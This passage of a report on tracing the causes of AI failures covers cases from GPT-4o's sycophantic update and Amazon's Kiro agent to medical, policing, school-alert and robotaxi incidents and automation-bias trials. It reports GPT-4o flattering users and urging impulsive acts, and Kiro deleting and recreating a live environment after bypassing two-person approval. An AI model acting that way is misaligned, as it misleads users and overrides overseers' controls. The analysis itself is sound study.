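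If the experiments were sound, they show that the behaviour depended on these instructions, but the weights may also have contributed. The instructions told Grok to be blunt and match a post's tone, not to praise Hitler, and a model with firmer limits might have refused to do so. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a description of the model. Testing other models with the same instructions and posts would help show how much of the fault was specific to Grok's weights.

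### A fault in training at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI had a failure that did come from the model's weights. It updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

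The update looked good in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI could have prevented the harm without changing the training by heeding those testers.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version of the model. The fault was in the model's weights, so anyone who inferred the cause from the first fix would have wrongly blamed the prompt.

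These companies chose what to publish, so a handful of postmortems cannot show how often the model's weights cause a failure. The postmortems also all describe sudden changes, which are much easier to investigate than old flaws. Users notice that a product has got worse, and engineers can look at what they changed and undo it. If GPT-4o had flattered people as much since its first release, OpenAI would have had no better version to restore and might not have treated the flattery as an incident.

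### Amazon's outage and the Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, one service of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), in the Financial Times, reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

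In a published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. It also described the disruption as extremely limited, saying that the service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, failed in one of 39 regions and that no customers contacted Amazon about it. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

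The two explanations are compatible. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes. Tighter access controls would probably have prevented the outage, but so would an agent that fixed the bug without deleting anything. Gizmodo similarly accepts that a person could have made the same error but notes that an AI agent made it in this case.

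Amazon's explanation supports a sensible fix, which is to require approval before any engineer or agent can delete a live system. However, Amazon develops Kiro and has an interest in protecting its reputation, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Better evidence would be a comparison of how often agents and engineers with the same access make destructive changes. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but that is weak support unless someone has checked.

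An engineer who accepted Amazon's account would probably record the outage as a configuration problem or an operator error. The list of causes in the first Microsoft study includes both but has no entry for a bad decision by an agent.

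## Field studies and investigated accidents

Engineers' logs rarely record what people did with a system's output. Researchers can learn this by watching people at work, and investigators can learn it by questioning witnesses after an accident. Their evidence can cover every stage from the input to the final action, but only for one clinic, arrest or crash at a time. In several of the cases below, a system made a mistake and people then missed a chance to limit the damage. In a 2026 case, a driverless car stopped where it should have, then drove on illegally after a human assistant gave it the wrong answer.

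### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if nobody notices in time. Nurses in Thai clinics photograph patients' retinas to check for this damage. They usually emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks and received the results one to two weeks later. Google developed a deep-learning system that could assess a photograph on the spot.

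*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor et al., 2020) describes how a Google system performed at eleven clinics. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor photographs to avoid unreliable readings. But nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad lighting. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

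Staff told the affected patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. The nurses thought some of the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing them. Slow internet also caused delays, because the system processed the images on remote servers. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

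A laboratory would class a dim photograph as a pre-analytical error, like a blood sample that staff have to reject. Rejecting the photograph was probably safer than guessing. But Google chose the quality threshold, and a model trained on worse photographs might have read many of the rejected ones. The clinics could also have asked a specialist to look at a rejected photograph before sending the patient elsewhere. Some nurses already sent worrying images to specialists by instant message and occasionally got an answer within hours.

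A larger study of the Thai programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. As a precaution, retina specialists also read every image. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) to a specialist because they had signs of eye disease, poor eyesight or photographs the system could not grade.

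The system's high accuracy is consistent with the nurses' complaints, because accuracy measures how well it reads an eye and the nurses were worried about patients who made the trip and left without a reading. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a comment in a medical journal, accepts that the results support the system's robustness, but finds more value in what the study reveals about delivering care, where it says important questions remain.

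Google's system is still in use in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where it has screened more than 600,000 patients, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. The researchers wanted to check its performance after this much use partly because staff may change how they take photographs or calibrate their cameras, which could make the readings worse even if the model stays the same.

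### A sepsis alarm that relied on doctors' suspicions

The problem with the input to a sepsis model from Epic, a US maker of hospital records software, was much harder to notice than a photograph that is too dark. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model calculates a risk score from a patient's records so that staff can start treatment early.

A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not:

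AUC = P(score with sepsis > score without sepsis)

Epic had claimed an AUC between 0.73 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients in 2021, they got 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one who had it.

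One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors often do this because they already suspect an infection, so a high score could simply reflect their suspicion. A later Michigan analysis, published in 2024, tested this by restricting the data the model could use. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time when they counted predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A warning would have been most useful before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Using only predictions made before that order, the model ranked patients correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

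The antibiotic orders were recorded accurately. The fault was in the design of the model, which was meant to give early warning but depended on those orders. An auditor who checked each patient's data for errors would not have found this fault.

Sepsis alerts more than doubled in the weeks after hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients, because the model could not easily distinguish the effects of the virus from those of bacterial sepsis. As in the earlier mammography example, a coder could attribute the extra alerts either to the input, since the patients had changed, or to the model.

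Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Hospitals could have caught the problem with the original version by testing it on old records before switching it on. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the problem, because a few false alarms look much the same whether the model's AUC is 0.63 or 0.83.

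### Facial-recognition matches that police treated as identifications

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's security video, and the software had returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. The report on the search included a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

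A detective then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor, who picked Williams. But the contractor had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video. The police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The software had made an error, but its users had a written warning that such errors happen. Searching a large database almost inevitably produces some false matches. If the software wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten innocent people, whether or not the thief is in the database.

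The photo line-up relied on the same resemblance as the software's match, so it was not an independent check. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, and the contractor was then asked who looked like that man. If someone resembles a thief closely enough for software to misidentify him, a human may well make the same mistake. The police could have stopped the error by looking for evidence that did not depend on Williams's face, such as where he had been on the day of the theft.

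Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial-recognition match or a line-up held directly after one. The line-up rule matters more, since officers who arrest someone after a line-up can say they relied on a witness.

By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a facial-recognition match. At least one more has come to light since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. These counts are minimums, because police don't always disclose that they used the software. No national figure exists for how many searches police run, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

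Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, may explain such arrests, but police also arrested the wrong people after poor line-ups long before they had this software. Unlike an account of one arrest, experiments can separate the effect of the machine's suggestion from ordinary carelessness.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The school system uses software from Omnilert to search its security camera images for guns, and the software flagged him. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and found no weapon.

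This is the school incident in which Jiao and colleagues listed a lack of human confirmation as a contributing failure. In fact there was a confirmation step, and it worked. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
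| 7:17 p.m. | The principal tells the school's police officer about the alert, and the officer calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the school system's procedure, the safety staff call the police if they confirm an alert and take no further action if they cancel it. Principals receive the messages only for information. But Kenwood's principal did not know that the safety staff had cancelled this alert.

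Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how that happened, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

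The false alarm therefore got through because of a failed handoff. A conversation with the safety office in the eleven minutes between the cancellation and the principal's call would have stopped it. The school's officer or the precinct could also have asked whether anyone had confirmed the alert. The police department's own facilitator had helped to cancel the alert, but this information evidently did not reach the patrol officers in time. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the officers came to doubt the alert.

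The coding by Jiao and colleagues can be defended, because nobody had to confirm anything on the route that the warning actually took, from the principal to the school's officer to the precinct. But a school that reads "no human confirmation step" would hire somebody to review alerts. Baltimore County already had human review, but it lacked a reliable way to withdraw a warning that people had received.

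The detector made the first mistake, so the model failed under the rule that looks for the first departure. But the mistake may not have been unusual. School staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Police pointed guns at a boy with a bag of crisps, yet the superintendent and Omnilert both defended the system as having worked as designed, Government Technology reported. Their defense is accurate in a narrow sense, because the design relies on people to reject nearly every alert.

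With so many false alarms, sending each one to more people adds risk. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police. Suppose each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them misses it is:

1 − 0.999¹⁵ = 1.5%

Across 1,000 cancelled alerts, this would happen about 15 times, though most people who missed a cancellation presumably would not call the police. The inspector general recommended having the safety office review how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and holding training twice a year. School officials said that principals had received training before the system went live, but they could not produce attendance records.

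Some facts are still in dispute. A company spokesperson blamed how the bag was lit and other problems with the image, while the inspector general wrote that the software had reacted to the position and movement of Allen's hand. The inspector general also found no racial bias in the software, which does not take race into account. Allen is Black, and his grandfather questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Examining the software can't settle that question, because the principal made the decision to call.

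The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* describes the case as a false alert by a gun detection system, but a CNN report stored with the entry mentions that the school district's security staff had cancelled the alert. The principal missed the cancellation, and coders who work from the short description could easily miss it too.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash.

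The woman was crossing against a red light when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph, then ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because its wheels were slipping, not because its software had recognised that a person was underneath.

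Exponent traced the car's second movement to two errors. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, which required the car to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it would have been allowed to stay, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The map was an input to the driving software, so the failure began partly at the input stage.

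The car's left-hand camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, but that a reasonable human driver would probably not have reacted in time. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) examines what happened a few seconds earlier, when the woman walked across the Cruise car's own lane and the car kept accelerating towards her because its software predicted she would be out of the way. Koopman argues that this potentially broke a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk.

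Exponent found no hardware or software failure, in the sense of a component that had stopped working. Koopman responds that a design can be inadequate even if every part works. Someone classifying the accident's causes who looked only for broken parts would have to conclude that nothing was wrong with the car.

Koopman also argues that the car should have needed approval from Cruise's remote assistance staff before moving again. The staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. It was already pulling over by then, so they could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited.

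### What Cruise did not tell the regulators

Cruise had evidence of the dragging within minutes, but the information took hours to reach its managers. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the night's events from over 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 people.

| Time | What happened inside Cruise |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash happens, and remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| About 9:45 p.m. | Support contractors begin to reach the scene, where one photographs a trail of blood |
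| 12:16 a.m. | Press staff draft a statement that the car stopped completely straight after the impact |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full video is ready, but nobody receives a notification |
| 2:23 a.m. | The contractor's photographs are in the company's database |
| 3:45 a.m. | A director tells colleagues that the car moved after the crash, apparently with the woman under it |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a link to the full video |

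Several small handoffs failed. The contractor who took the photographs was told to bring the phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the photographs in the usual online channel, apparently to protect the woman's privacy. The computer system notified staff only after it had processed all the car's data, more than four hours after the video was ready. Meanwhile, senior managers were focused on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision.

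Koopman writes that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, but the evidence is fairly thin. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one operator saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and another saw the car already pulling over. This does not quite establish that either realised she was underneath the car. Neither operator spoke to Quinn Emanuel.

By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed officials. The briefers planned to play the full video without explaining what it showed. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

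Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, are harder to excuse. Cruise had to describe, within a day, the events before, during and after the crash, and its description left out the dragging. It sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the description then or in a second report ten days after the crash. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise's 30-day report did mention the dragging.

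California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed the cars, said it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video the department had been shown. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise, according to the company's employees.

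Investigators reached different conclusions about why Cruise omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility and agreed to pay $500,000. The agreement lets Cruise avoid prosecution if it meets certain conditions.

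Cruise's admission is probably better evidence than Quinn Emanuel's finding, because the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Still, companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, and the agreement does not show what each employee intended.

The missing information mattered for other people on the road because any Cruise car with the same software could have made the same mistake. The permit stayed in force for three weeks after the crash. Regulators could have acted sooner if they had known on 3 October that a car had driven off with a person underneath it. Cruise's software recall in November covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

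### When the remote assistant was wrong

Koopman's proposal that a person should approve a car's next move depends on the person getting it right. A case in Austin, Texas, shows what can happen when the person gets it wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

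The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

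The car would presumably have stayed where it was if the assistant had said yes or had not answered. The human check introduced the error that led the car to break the law, so adding a person does not always make a system safer. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The investigators had not determined a probable cause when they published these preliminary facts in March 2026. To do so, they would need to know what the human assistant could see, how long the assistant had to answer and how many other cars the assistant was helping. If the video was blurred or the bus was partly hidden, the mistake began with the assistant's view of the scene. It would also help to know why the software accepted an answer that may have conflicted with its own camera footage.

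This was one of many similar events, and the others may have had different causes. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year by the time Waymo announced a recall in December. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, so Waymo evidently thought that software was at least part of the problem. A reader needs both the January case and the recall notice to see that the assistant and the car may each have been at fault.

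Waymo had an earlier chance to prevent the January incident. The Austin school district said that five of the passes happened in November, after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem (Shepardson, 2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving, and said the company refused. Federal investigators are looking into another pass on 25 March, after the recall, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

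Remote staff can also do their job well. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, it braked and stayed in its lane, and a remote assistant called the emergency services before directing it to the kerb. The student had minor injuries. Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo car did not pull over until a person had responded to the collision.

### From single cases to frequencies

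A detailed investigation can establish how a failure happened, and sometimes this is enough to reject a proposed remedy without statistics. In the Kenwood case, police came even though the human review was prompt and correct, so such a review does not guarantee that they will stay away.

Estimating how often such failures happen is much harder. Cruise described the October crash as the first injury to a pedestrian involving one of its driverless cars in over five million miles. Even if that is right, a single event gives a very imprecise rate. If such injuries happen independently, one in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from about one in 200 million miles to one in 900,000. One injury is also too few to estimate a separate rate for each stage.

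Investigators also choose their cases because something went visibly wrong. If the patrol officers at Kenwood had been busy elsewhere, or had found nobody outside the school, the principal would still have missed the cancellation, but there would probably have been no inquiry. The safety staff's successes also go unseen, because nobody investigates an alert they cancelled without incident.

Investigations are also much better than incident databases at finding human mistakes, which could make such mistakes seem more common than they are. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers found many failed handoffs by reading employees' messages from the night of the crash. Even a model's developer would find it difficult to study the model's errors that closely. A fair comparison would take a random sample of uses, including those in which nothing went wrong, and examine each stage with equal effort. The Thai programme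 came close to this for one stage, because specialists read every image the system had assessed, whether or not anyone had complained.

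## Experiments on people who use AI output

Experimenters can test how advice affects people's actions by giving many people the same task and the same model, then changing only the advice or the way it reaches them. Investigators cannot rerun a real arrest or crash with different advice. In one trial, three chatbots working alone named a relevant illness in 95% of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 35%. Other experiments suggest that doctors often accept wrong suggestions. But in Swedish breast screening, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

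### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written descriptions of an illness and asked them to act as if it were their own. Each person responded to up to two of ten scenarios. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were marked correct on conditions if they named at least one from that list.

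The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions.

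| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

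The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded less than 48% of the time. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Choosing the right action matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the gap between models and users is much smaller for that choice. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time, about 13 points more than the participants, and for Llama 3 the difference could be due to chance. The 60-point gap in identifying conditions may also partly reflect the scoring, because participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average and a model that lists more is more likely to include a correct one.

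### Where the right answers got lost

The conversations show roughly where the loss on conditions occurred. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their answers, so at least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned one.

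To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

If asking questions is part of a medical chatbot's job, some of the information missing from patients' messages is a fault in the served model, although a laboratory would call it a pre-analytical error. Patients often don't know which details matter, and a doctor who heard about an unspecified pain would ask where it was. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis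 in 66 cases.

Two conversations with GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, show how hard it is to separate the user's errors from the model's. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributes this to slight differences in wording, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. Although the first participant left this out, the symptoms they reported were alarming enough for a careful doctor to ask more questions or send the patient to hospital.

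The chatbots contributed to the second loss, which looks like a failure of interpretation, by making the right answer hard to pick out. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Unlike the heart-monitor users described earlier, who misread a single correct result, these participants had to find a correct condition among wrong ones. Two of them seem to have judged the advice by how it was delivered, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

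Developers could miss both losses if they test only with software. Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Scores on medical exam questions also predicted users' results poorly. In several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

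### Newer models and newer trials

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but this alone can't improve the first result much, because the old ones already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. A large improvement would require models to ask better questions and give clearer answers. The advice on what to do has more room for improvement.

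Tests of newer models suggest that they still often fail to ask for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The models were more reliable at recognising explicit signs of an emergency than at recognising incomplete descriptions. When they had too little information, they often advised non-urgent care instead of asking for more.

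What other people say to the user can also affect the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which some scenarios included family or friends playing down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made ChatGPT Health far more likely to change the urgency it recommended (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. Real patients could easily include similar comments when they describe their symptoms.

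Several newer studies test ways to improve the conversation itself. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions that guided people step by step before a doctor's appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 adults in the United States. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about equally safe. Participants in those conversations were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are encouraging, but the Oxford trial measured whether people understood the advice, which is different from feeling prepared.

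*SymptomAI* (2026) is larger still, with 13,917 users of the Fitbit app randomly assigned to one of five versions of a symptom checker. Some versions were told to ask follow-up questions, which the researchers expected to make the diagnoses more accurate. The main outcome is the quality of the system's list of possible diagnoses, which can reveal when information didn't reach the model, but not what users miss in the answer.

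Some evidence also suggests that a purpose-built tool can change what patients do. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of patients' intentions and actual care after they used a symptom checker. The patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. None of these newer studies repeats the full Oxford comparison between a model alone, people using it and people without it, so it is unclear how much of the gap current chatbots have closed.

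### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

The participants in Oxford had no medical training, but experts can also go wrong with AI advice. Lawyers have submitted AI-generated citations to courts without checking them, which suggests that professionals accept machine output too readily. These cases don't show how often that happens, because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers catch. An experimenter can measure the rate by planting a known number of errors and counting how many of them people accept.

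In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 incorrect.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was correct | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
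|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong. The drop doesn't show how much harm the bad advice did because, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, the researchers did not test how the radiologists performed without any suggestions. If the very experienced group would have rated 80% of the 12 mammograms correctly unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered its accuracy by about 35 percentage points. If those mammograms were hard and the group would have rated only 60% correctly, the suggestions lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because two neighbouring ratings can lead to the same next step.

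*Automation bias in action*, a smaller 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, includes the missing comparison. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first assessed the mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they assessed them again with a real commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* explains. The final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

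For those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. They also looked at these images slightly less closely, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. They seem to have been reassured because the tool flagged nothing.

False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39%, compared with 21% when they worked unaided. This may be because many of the marks had low scores, which readers took as a sign that the area was probably harmless. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked a suspicious area fell from six to two. Readers were far better at rejecting a false mark than at noticing a missing one, so automation bias does not describe all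 of the results well.

### Doctors who used language models

Language models give advice in sentences, which gives doctors more to check and may also make the advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got its normal recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

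Doctors offered correct advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's advice was flawed, so if the correct half did no harm, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These gaps appeared even though only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

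Every doctor in that trial had access to AI advice, so the result does not show that they would have done better without it. In trials that include people without AI, those with it often do better, at least when nobody has tampered with the advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Students with a language model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of those without one were.

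Qualified doctors have less to gain. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions on 70 American doctors. The doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources such as search engines and medical reference sites, and 82% to 85% with the AI system. The system alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

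So the same habit of following the model can raise or lower a doctor's score. The students and the American doctors benefited because the advice was usually good, and the doctors in Pakistan did worse when it wasn't. A doctor who ignored AI would avoid its mistakes but also lose the benefit of its good advice.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that this trade-off can turn out well is a trial in which radiologists used AI to screen real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with standard Swedish practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard screening.

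According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted mammograms for reading by either one or two radiologists and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. No woman got a result from software alone, but the AI replaced the second reader in some cases.

The trial measured sensitivity by following the women after screening. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a screening that found nothing and the next one.

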